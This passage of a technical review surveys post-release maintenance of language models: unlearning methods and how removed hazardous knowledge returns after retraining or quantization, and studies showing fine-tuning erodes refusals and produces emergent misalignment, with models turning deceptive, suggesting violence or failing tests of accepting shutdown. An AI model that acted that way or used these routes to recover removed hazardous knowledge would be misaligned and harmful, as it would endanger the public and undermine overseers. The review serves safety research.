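The modified model learned quickly. With full fine-tuning, the model learned less in the same number of steps and became worse at school maths. Goyal and colleagues also tried choosing slots by how much each contributed to the KL divergence between slot use in the new batch and in the background text. This worked better than TF-IDF on one set of questions and worse on another. The study makes the method easier to try, but it used a very small model and didn't include a comparison with LoRA.

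Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is still simpler for individual facts. They hope sparse updates will eventually help models learn from experience in areas such as programming, where looking up a document is often not enough, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Keeping refusals and honesty

Most of these experiments measured whether a model could still answer questions, solve problems or write code. A model could keep those abilities and still become more willing to help with dangerous requests, because fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the new data is harmless.

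Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged them with three tests of ability. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 3.4 points across the five tests after reinforcement learning to follow instructions. That could mean a small decline on every test, or a 17-point fall on one safety test and no change on the others. *RL's Razor* similarly includes TruthfulQA in its average of six tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is only one part of honesty, so a model could do well on it and still falsely claim to have run code.

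Chen and colleagues' separate test of conversation shows how much training can change a model's general behaviour. Before training, judges preferred Llama 3.1 8B's replies to GPT-4's in 41.6% of cases. That share fell to 0.0% after fine-tuning on Countdown puzzles, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

A maintainer can protect refusals more directly by applying output matching to them. Before the update, the maintainer records how the current model responds to a varied set of dangerous requests and to harmless ones that sound similar. Training then penalises KL divergence from those responses, and the maintainer reports the divergence separately from any average score across abilities. Someone should read the recorded responses before training, because matching them would also preserve any bad refusals.

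## Unlearning: removing outdated or harmful knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. A maintainer may want to remove knowledge because it is out of date, concerns a private person or could help someone cause serious harm. A model can stop showing a fact that its weights still hold, and it would still fully pass many published unlearning tests.

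### Four aims

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for goals that need different methods and different tests. Four of these goals matter for maintenance:

- Matching a model that never saw the data. If D is the training data and F the part to remove (the forget set), the result should behave like a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so the definition compares distributions of possible models: Dist(Θ′, Θ_R) ≤ τ, where Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R the retrained one and τ the difference that the developer will tolerate.
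- Making the knowledge hard to recover, even for someone who rewords questions or trains the model further.
- Stopping the model from stating it, whatever the weights contain.
- Marking a fact as superseded. The model keeps the old fact with its dates, and gives the new one when a question is about the present.

Unlearning can aim to match a model retrained without the data or to suppress specific knowledge, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a developer removes an interview with a Finnish novelist. A model retrained without the interview might still infer her nationality from her surname. An unlearned model that refuses to answer is less like the retrained model, yet it scores better on any test that only counts correct answers about her and treats fewer as better.

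Many unlearning tests measure how well a model suppresses knowledge, as Yoon and colleagues show for four common benchmarks. TOFU teaches a model facts about invented authors, and its original scoring compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those facts, though several later papers drop the comparison. MUSE, which uses news and books, makes this comparison when testing for privacy leaks, but otherwise measures how much of the removed text the model can still reproduce. RWKU covers real people and other real entities, and WMDP consists of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Neither includes a retrained model, so both measure suppression.

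### A former chief executive, an erasure request and a dangerous technique

When Tom Okafor replaces Ana Ruiz as chief executive of Northwind, the maintainer needs the model to treat her tenure as over. Removing every page that names her as chief executive and retraining from scratch would meet the strictest definition of unlearning but produce a worse model. That model could not identify who ran Northwind in February or explain why Ruiz's name is on an old contract, and it might not have information about Okafor either.

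Deletion is therefore usually wrong for a fact that used to be true. It makes more sense for a claim that was always false, or for something like a leaked password that the model has no good reason to repeat. In their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues point out that a tester who ignores this distinction may mistake a correct historical answer for a failed removal. They want each request to state whether the old value should disappear, rank lower, remain as a dated version or stay in historical records. Tests should check whether the model acts on the old value, for example by sending Ruiz a contract to sign.

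An erasure request, by contrast, is a complaint about the use of someone's data. For example, a person may ask a company to delete their home address, perhaps under the European Union's "right to be forgotten". The natural aim is a model that was never trained on it. But the address may also appear in documents that nobody has identified, and retraining a large model for each request is far too expensive.

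Copies may also survive outside the model's weights. Xu and colleagues describe an audit of chatbot memory in which researchers planted secrets in conversations, then deleted the conversations but left their summaries. In the worst-affected part of memory, the leakage score was 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries halved these scores, and purging everything brought them to zero.

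If a method suppresses the address too strongly, the model assigns it a much lower probability than a model never trained on it would, and an observer may infer that someone had it removed. This is one reason a method can suppress text very well and still score badly on privacy.

For dangerous technical knowledge, the hardest part is deciding what to include in F. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must "forget" bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. The ability may come from thousands of individually harmless pages. Refusals and filters may be enough if the provider keeps the weights private and monitors use, but not once anyone can download the weights and train them further. The developer of an open model therefore needs to make the knowledge hard to recover.

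### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training makes an answer y to a question x more probable by lowering −log p_θ(y | x). Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, by minimising

L_GA = E_forget [log p_θ(y | x)]

This loss has no minimum, because log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero. Its gradient also grows as the model forgets. The gradient on the correct token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.999 when p = 0.001. Training therefore pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving, and damages other knowledge stored in the same weights.

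Gradient difference adds a term for examples the model should keep (the retain set):

L_GD = E_forget [log p_θ(y | x)] − λ E_retain [log p_θ(y | x)]

The added retain-set term gives other knowledge only limited protection. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random on the retain set gives a loss of about ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 per token. The forget term can fall by much more than that, so the total loss can decrease even if the model forgets everything.

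Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the push by comparing the current model with the original, p₀:

L_NPO = (2/β) E_forget [log(1 + r^β)], where r = p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. If training makes each token of a 20-token answer ten times less probable, r falls to 10⁻²⁰. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is then about 0.02, and training has nearly stopped changing the weights for that answer.

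In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) tested all three methods on Llama 2 7B, removing knowledge of TOFU's invented authors in three successive batches. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. They reworded the questions about removed authors, which is probably why even the original model scored only about 0.5 on them.

| | Removed authors, batch 1 | Other authors, batch 1 | World facts, batch 1 | Removed authors, batch 3 | Other authors, batch 3 | World facts, batch 3 |
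| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

After one batch of gradient ascent, the model had lost about a quarter of its score on other authors, slightly more than the fifth it had lost on the authors it was supposed to forget. By the third batch it was useless. Gradient difference, which includes a retain term, led to the same collapse. NPO, which Bae and colleagues also ran with a retain term, damaged knowledge close to the target. The model still knew world facts but lost about a sixth of its score on the other invented authors, a loss that general tests alone would have missed.

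### RMU

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's internal vectors. Let h_θ(x) be the vector at a chosen layer for a token of text x, and h₀(x) the same vector in the original model. RMU picks a random direction u and a length c, and minimises

L_RMU = E_forget ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

On hazardous text, later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector every time, which contains little usable information. On harmless text, they should receive the same vectors as before unlearning, but the retain term protects only the kinds of text that the developer sampled. Knowledge of ordinary virology is at particular risk of damage because the model's internal vectors for it resemble those for hazardous text.

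In its original tests on the small model Zephyr 7B, RMU largely preserved general knowledge. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, found much more damage with Llama 3.1 8B. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 72.7% to 32.5%, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 68.4% to 53.4%. NPO removed less of the hazardous knowledge, with 38.4% accuracy on the biology questions, and preserved more general knowledge, with 58.4% on MMLU. Chen, Gong and colleagues used both as baselines for their own method, so they may not have tuned either as carefully as its inventors would have.

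Unlearning can also affect safety behaviour. According to Xu and colleagues, studies have found that removing a narrow set of knowledge can make a model misbehave more broadly, and that malicious removal requests can weaken its refusals. A provider should therefore check who is requesting a removal and retest the model's refusals afterwards.

### CURaTE: checking questions against a list

Bae and colleagues leave the weights alone. Their system, CURaTE, keeps a list of forget requests and refuses any question that closely matches one.

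Before release, they train an embedding model to recognise when two questions ask for the same thing. A language model takes an ordinary question and writes a paraphrase, plus a question that looks similar but means something else. It also writes a misleading variant of the paraphrase. For each pair, the training loss is proportional to

y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

where d is the distance between the two embeddings (one minus their cosine similarity), y is 1 for a true paraphrase and 0 otherwise, and m is a margin. Training pulls paraphrases together and pushes the misleading pairs at least m apart.

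After release, the system embeds each new forget request and adds it to the list. For every user question, it finds the most similar request. If the similarity reaches a threshold δ, the user gets a stock reply such as "I don't know". Otherwise the model answers normally.

After three batches of TOFU authors had been removed, CURaTE scored 0.04 on those authors and 0.96 on other authors. The second score was almost the same as the original model's, and the score on world facts did not change. In another benchmark, adding a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about four minutes for NPO, and checking a question took about 0.01 seconds.

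CURaTE's accuracy depends on the misleading pairs. Across four benchmarks, 90% of its refusals were correct, and it refused 93% of the questions it should have. When Bae and colleagues replaced the misleading questions with random ones, only 58% of refusals were correct. The full version can still refuse too much. In a test on false beliefs, its score on harmless lookalike questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Error rates in a real product could be different, because most users' questions have nothing to do with any unlearning request.

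CURaTE only stops the model from stating things, so anyone with a copy of the weights still has all the original knowledge. A question that leads to a private fact indirectly may also not resemble the stored request. Bae and colleagues did not fully test deliberate attempts to bypass the method, and they tried at most ten rounds of requests, whereas a large provider might receive millions. The list of stored requests also needs protection, since it records what people wanted removed.

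For an erasure request, CURaTE could still block an address within seconds while the company works on removing it more thoroughly. It would also keep working when the provider replaces the model behind it. It is the wrong tool for Northwind, because a stored request about its chief executive would also block questions about Okafor.

### Filtering the data before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

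Their filter begins with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier can then select which of the remaining documents to exclude. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. Much of this was probably harmless, since the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents when it was used in the final stage of training. Even so, the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

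Models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They learned little of the missing material even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This experiment also shows how hard it is to decide what score on a multiple-choice test should count as forgetting. Chen and colleagues treat 25%, the score for random choice, as perfect forgetting, but a model never trained on the subject could score much higher by sensible guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

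The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full test, so their models were weak. The results don't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing material from general biology.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defence they tried withstood the combination of further training and supplied documents.

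For a maintainer, the main limitation of filtering is that it happens before training, so it suits dangerous subjects that a developer can name in advance but can't handle an erasure request that arrives after training. The developer must also apply the same filter to the data for every later refresh, or the model may learn from new web text what its original training left out.

### Does removal survive further training?

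An unlearned model that stays in service will go through more training. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, measured how much removed knowledge came back in two situations. In one, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 general instructions that had nothing to do with the removed facts. In the other, they retrained it on a tenth of the removed facts and tested it on the rest. They used TOFU's invented authors and FaithUn, a set of multiple-choice questions about real people whom the model learned about in pretraining. These are the worst results across several training settings for Llama 3.2 3B, on a scale from 0 to 100:

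| | Right after removal | After general instructions | After a tenth of the removed facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented authors: gradient difference | 19 | 21 | 45 |
| Invented authors: RMU | 14 | 20 | 88 |
| Invented authors: NPO | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Real people: gradient difference | 0 | 33 | 48 |
| Real people: RMU | 0 | 14 | 53 |
| Real people: NPO | 0 | 8 | 8 |

After unlearning with RMU, retraining the model on only a tenth of the facts about the invented authors restored almost all of them. This suggests that RMU had mostly blocked access to knowledge still in the weights.

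A model that had never learned the facts about real people would still get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. The scores of zero therefore mean that the model was avoiding the correct answers, not that the facts had been perfectly removed. Part of the later rise may be a return to guessing.

Removal by NPO was the most durable, but accuracy on facts about real people that the model was supposed to keep fell from 89% to 56%. A removal can last because the method has destroyed so much other knowledge.

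A model may also seem to resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. To avoid this, Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on the removed facts and record the change in weights, Δ. They then add Δ to the model to simulate future training, and train it to keep those facts suppressed. A KL penalty keeps its answers to other questions close to those of a reference model.

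The choice of reference matters a great deal. If the reference lacks Δ, the penalty treats everything the model learned from Δ as damage, including useful changes. The researchers therefore add Δ to the reference as well, so that the penalty applies only to changes made by the defence. They tested the two versions on the invented authors, starting from gradient difference:

| | Removed facts after retraining on a tenth | Accuracy on news classification, learned afterwards |
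| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Reference without Δ | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Reference with Δ | 25.0 | 85.2% |

Both references roughly halved recovery, but only the one that included Δ left the model able to learn a new task well. The defence has limits, since adding it to RMU still left a recovery score of 52.

### Does removal survive rounding?

Providers often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory, a step called quantization. Four-bit storage allows only 16 values within each group of weights, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of those values.

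Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to a model's weights to protect other knowledge. *QUAIL* reports a median change of about 10⁻⁵ or less. Quantizing the model to four bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If the weights in a group lie between −0.08 and 0.08, these values are about 0.011 apart, so a change of 10⁻⁵ has roughly a one in a thousand chance of moving a weight to a different value. The original and unlearned models therefore round to almost the same weights, and the removal is largely undone. With eight bits there are 256 values, and the chance rises to about one in sixty.

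The experiments fit this explanation. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding can restore at least 80% of the removed knowledge. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), four-bit rounding did the most harm to unlearning, while eight-bit results stayed close to those at full precision. Unlearning by gradient ascent survived four-bit rounding, but it had also badly damaged the model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that rounding weakens forgetting more than it weakens general ability.

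One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer layers. Wang and colleagues update only the layers that matter most for forgetting, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that this moves a larger share of the edited weights to new four-bit values.

The effect of rounding on unlearning still varies with the material. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding raised the new method's score for remembered facts from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles, but lowered it from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. A provider that serves a rounded model therefore needs to test removal on that version, because results at full precision are a poor guide to what users will get.

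### How much of the damage can a developer repair?

Chen and colleagues asked whether the side effects of unlearning are necessary. They call a change "recoverable drift" if a developer can reverse it without bringing back the removed knowledge.

One unlearning method first edits the weights to weaken the target facts. It then trains the model to match the original's outputs on unrelated text by lowering KL(π₀‖π_θ), where π₀ is the original model and π_θ the current one. During this training, each target fact's score must stay below a fixed limit, which is its score under the original model minus log 2. The score is the average log-probability per token of the fact's answer after a question it answers, minus the same average after a similar question it doesn't answer.

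For Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, the results were:

| | Hazardous questions correct | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| After the edits | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| After repair with the limit | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| After repair without the limit | 44.6% | 64.8% |

The repair recovered 5.9 of the 10.5 points of general knowledge lost to the edits (about 56%), with no increase in hazardous knowledge. Without the limit, it recovered only one more point but also restored about half of the lost accuracy on hazardous questions. A maintainer who tries to fix an unlearned model by matching it to its predecessor could easily restore hazardous knowledge in this way.

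The limit is fairly lenient, because subtracting log 2 only requires the answer's average probability per token, relative to the control question, to halve. The repair also didn't make the removal permanent. After 32 steps of harmless further training, the model kept about 70% of its forgetting score, compared with 62% for RMU and 17% for a method that smooths the model's attention.

### Retesting earlier removals

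Several routine maintenance operations can directly undo a removal. Replay may train the model on the deleted documents again. Output matching can restore the old answers if it uses replies recorded before the removal. Averaging an unlearned model's weights with its predecessor's reverses half of the weight change.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose treating removal as something to maintain. After later fine-tuning, merging, a further removal request or the rebuilding of a retrieval index, the maintainer would repeat the tests for earlier removals. (How soon to do so is a separate question about how long test results stay valid.) At each later time h, a removal passes only if

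V ≤ ε, Q_h ≥ η and D_h ≤ κ

where V is how much of the target's influence remains, Q_h is performance on what the model should keep, and D_h is unintended change elsewhere. The maintainer sets the three limits before testing. The condition on V must hold for every route by which the information could return, including summaries and caches, and an untested route doesn't count as a pass.

A close review of nine existing studies found little evidence that removed knowledge stays removed after later changes to the model. Three studies included partial tests, such as checking a model after further training or after rounding its weights, and the other six had none. A good average score after many removal requests isn't enough evidence, because it may hide the return of the knowledge removed first.

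A provider that handles 40 removals a month and refreshes its model monthly would have 480 removals to retest by the end of the first year. With CURaTE's list, the provider would need fewer tests of the weights, but a new product feature could still send questions to the model without checking them against the list.

Removed information can sometimes legitimately return to a model. If a removed address later appears in a public company register, a refresh could teach it to the model again, and the original request may or may not forbid that. Xu and colleagues want the removal policy to settle in advance whether this is allowed. A superseded fact should stay in the model as history, so after each refresh the maintainer has to check that the model names Okafor as Northwind's chief executive and still gives Ruiz for February.

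## Behavioural drift: how updates cause it and how it is measured

Checking that an updated model names Tom Okafor as Northwind's chief executive won't show whether its refusals, honesty or manner have drifted. Large providers can miss such drift before release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, both now long out of date, on popular datasets of ordinary requests with helpful replies. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

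| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. All of this damage resulted from a single pass through the data. With Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. In both models, safeguards also weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects.

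Mixing refusal examples into the training data helped only partly. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still nearly four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against caution. Neither idea says much about why a set of arithmetic problems should affect refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation. Like elastic weight consolidation, it uses the Fisher information matrix F, here computed on examples of safe behaviour. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

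½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

In the models studied, a few directions in weight space accounted for most of F. Safe behaviour changes a great deal when the weights move along those directions, but hardly at all along most others.

This ought to make unrelated training safe. If a model has 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update puts only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. But training isn't random, and its direction changes as it proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

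−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely while the second runs straight into them.

An example with two weights illustrates this. Let u be a weight that does not affect safety and s one that does, both starting at 0, and let the loss on the new task be −u − us. At the start, only changes in u reduce the loss, so training raises u and does not change s. Once u is above zero, raising s also reduces the loss, and s begins to grow as t²/2, where t is training time. Damage to safety is proportional to s², so it initially grows as t⁴. Over this period, doubling the training time makes s four times as large and the damage sixteen times as large. A maintainer who checks refusals early in training could see almost no damage and badly underestimate how much there will be by the end.

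Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training whenever the two terms behave as described. They did not test the fourth-power curve itself. Their experiments instead compared how harmful two small models became after training on different data, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
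| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful replies | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

In the paper's own results, Llama was as safe after LoRA training on summaries or maths as it was before. This contradicts the paper's claims that degradation is unavoidable and that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Qwen, however, became nearly as harmful after training on 100 maths problems as after training on bad medical advice.

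Springer and colleagues also tried to predict the harm by computing (ΔW)ᵀF(ΔW), where ΔW is the change in weights from training. When training changed all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. With LoRA, which many maintainers use, the score had no clear relationship to harm.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as unsafe, but its late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. The paper also reports that safety broke about equally whether the training examples were chosen at random or because their gradients conflicted most or least with safety. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by removing a few bad examples. Springer and colleagues, however, found that selection mattered when they trained all of Llama's weights. Training on 100 Alpaca examples selected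 by their gradients gave a score of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random ones. With LoRA, the selection made almost no difference.

### Narrow harmful training can spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or calling for the eradication of humanity. Kaplan recounts that the same code had little effect when the training conversations presented it as educational. The model therefore learned from the apparent intent as well as from the code.

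The headline rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team selected after seeing the results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random seeds, and asked it to complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the insecure and secure versions' scores, which excludes any damage that training on code would do whether or not the code was secure.

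The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds. Llama 3.1 70B and two base models showed it with one seed. The other seven did not show it, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped training with at least 90% of the coding skill learned and no statistically significant misalignment. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers intermediate versions of the model, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill.

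Their title overstates the case, though. When they trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned. Misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. Reckless medical advice is much closer to the harms their test measures, so early stopping seems to help mainly when the training subject and the side effect are very different.

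Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied a wider range of data and behaviours. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model taught to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' behaviour hardly changed.

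They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
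| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The deception figures are less alarming than they look, because the models already scored between 46% and 70% on that test before training. A shift of 0.425 would take a model that started at 60% to 77%.

An average can hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma 4 31B would look close to safe on its overall score, yet its answers became substantially more deceptive. The eight-question test common in this field can also miss such changes. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, while discrimination rose by 0.18. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

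Qwen3.8 27B may have changed little because most of its layers replace attention with a different mechanism, which the LoRA training left untouched. Another form of fine-tuning might change the model more.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models are more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. These results are compatible because the first correlation comes from models above 200 billion weights, and the second study tested nothing larger than 70 billion. Resistance also depends on the data. Insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models in the original study, but bad medical advice misaligned Qwen 2.5 7B in later work. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a model that resisted one dataset will resist others.

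### A measuring instrument for drift

Most of these studies report a rate before and after the update. Suppose a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The same model might produce both figures in separate tests, because its answers vary and the judge makes mistakes. Kaplan calculates that telling these two rates apart reliably takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Thousands of replies to the same eight questions would not be enough, because they reveal little about how the model would answer other questions.

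His instrument draws on how laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, then weigh objects of known mass, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect.

Each stem is a question about one disposition, which a language model rewords in six ways. Thirty stems test for self-interest by checking whether the model being evaluated declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. There are also 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, which are not reworded. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each reply into a category, and hedged answers count as not aligned.

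Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so a difficult question isn't mistaken for a difference between versions. If the old version gives the aligned answer to a particular wording and the new one doesn't, that pair of answers scores −1. Drift is the average score over all pairs, in percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, the software draws 30 questions at random with repeats allowed, recomputes the drift, and does this 10,000 times. It draws each question with all six of its wordings because the replies to them tend to be correlated.

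In the null test, every version answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Rescoring the same 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the scorer contributed at most 16% of the noise, so a better scorer would add little precision.

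To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. A known share of the answers was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. He compared each resulting model with one trained only on correct answers, so that the difference reflects the harmful content and not fine-tuning in general.

The **minimum detectable drift** is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The measured drift must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for the measured drift to reach it 80% of the time.

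The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems. If n₀ stems can detect a drift of d₀, the number needed to detect a drift of d is therefore

n = n₀ × (d₀ / d)²

With reasoning off, one comparison on Qwen could detect a drift of 6.5 points or more with 30 stems. Its standard error was 6.5 / 2.8 ≈ 2.3 points. Detecting a drift half that size, 3.25 points, would take 30 × 2² = 120 stems, and detecting 1 point would take almost 1,300. A maintainer who wants to miss a real change only 5% of the time, instead of 20%, must either accept a minimum detectable drift 1.29 times as large or use about 50 stems to keep it at 6.5 points.

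The smallest detectable change also varies with the model. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its readings were steady and 30 stems were enough to detect a change of about 3 points. Llama's answers varied more, and the smallest change detectable with the same stems was 8 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, it ranged from 11 to 23 points.

When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift could still be present, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Schreiber and Goldstein give no such bound for their safe stopping points. Each stopping point is the last version with no significant misalignment, so it could still have misalignment too small for the test to detect.

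### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5 9B can reason before it answers, and a developer can switch this off. Turning reasoning on or off changed the results far more than Kaplan's noise estimates could explain. The self-interest figures below show drift, in percentage points, from the model trained on correct advice. The medical figures show the share of answers to new medical questions that the classifier labelled harmful.

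| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama (no reasoning) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

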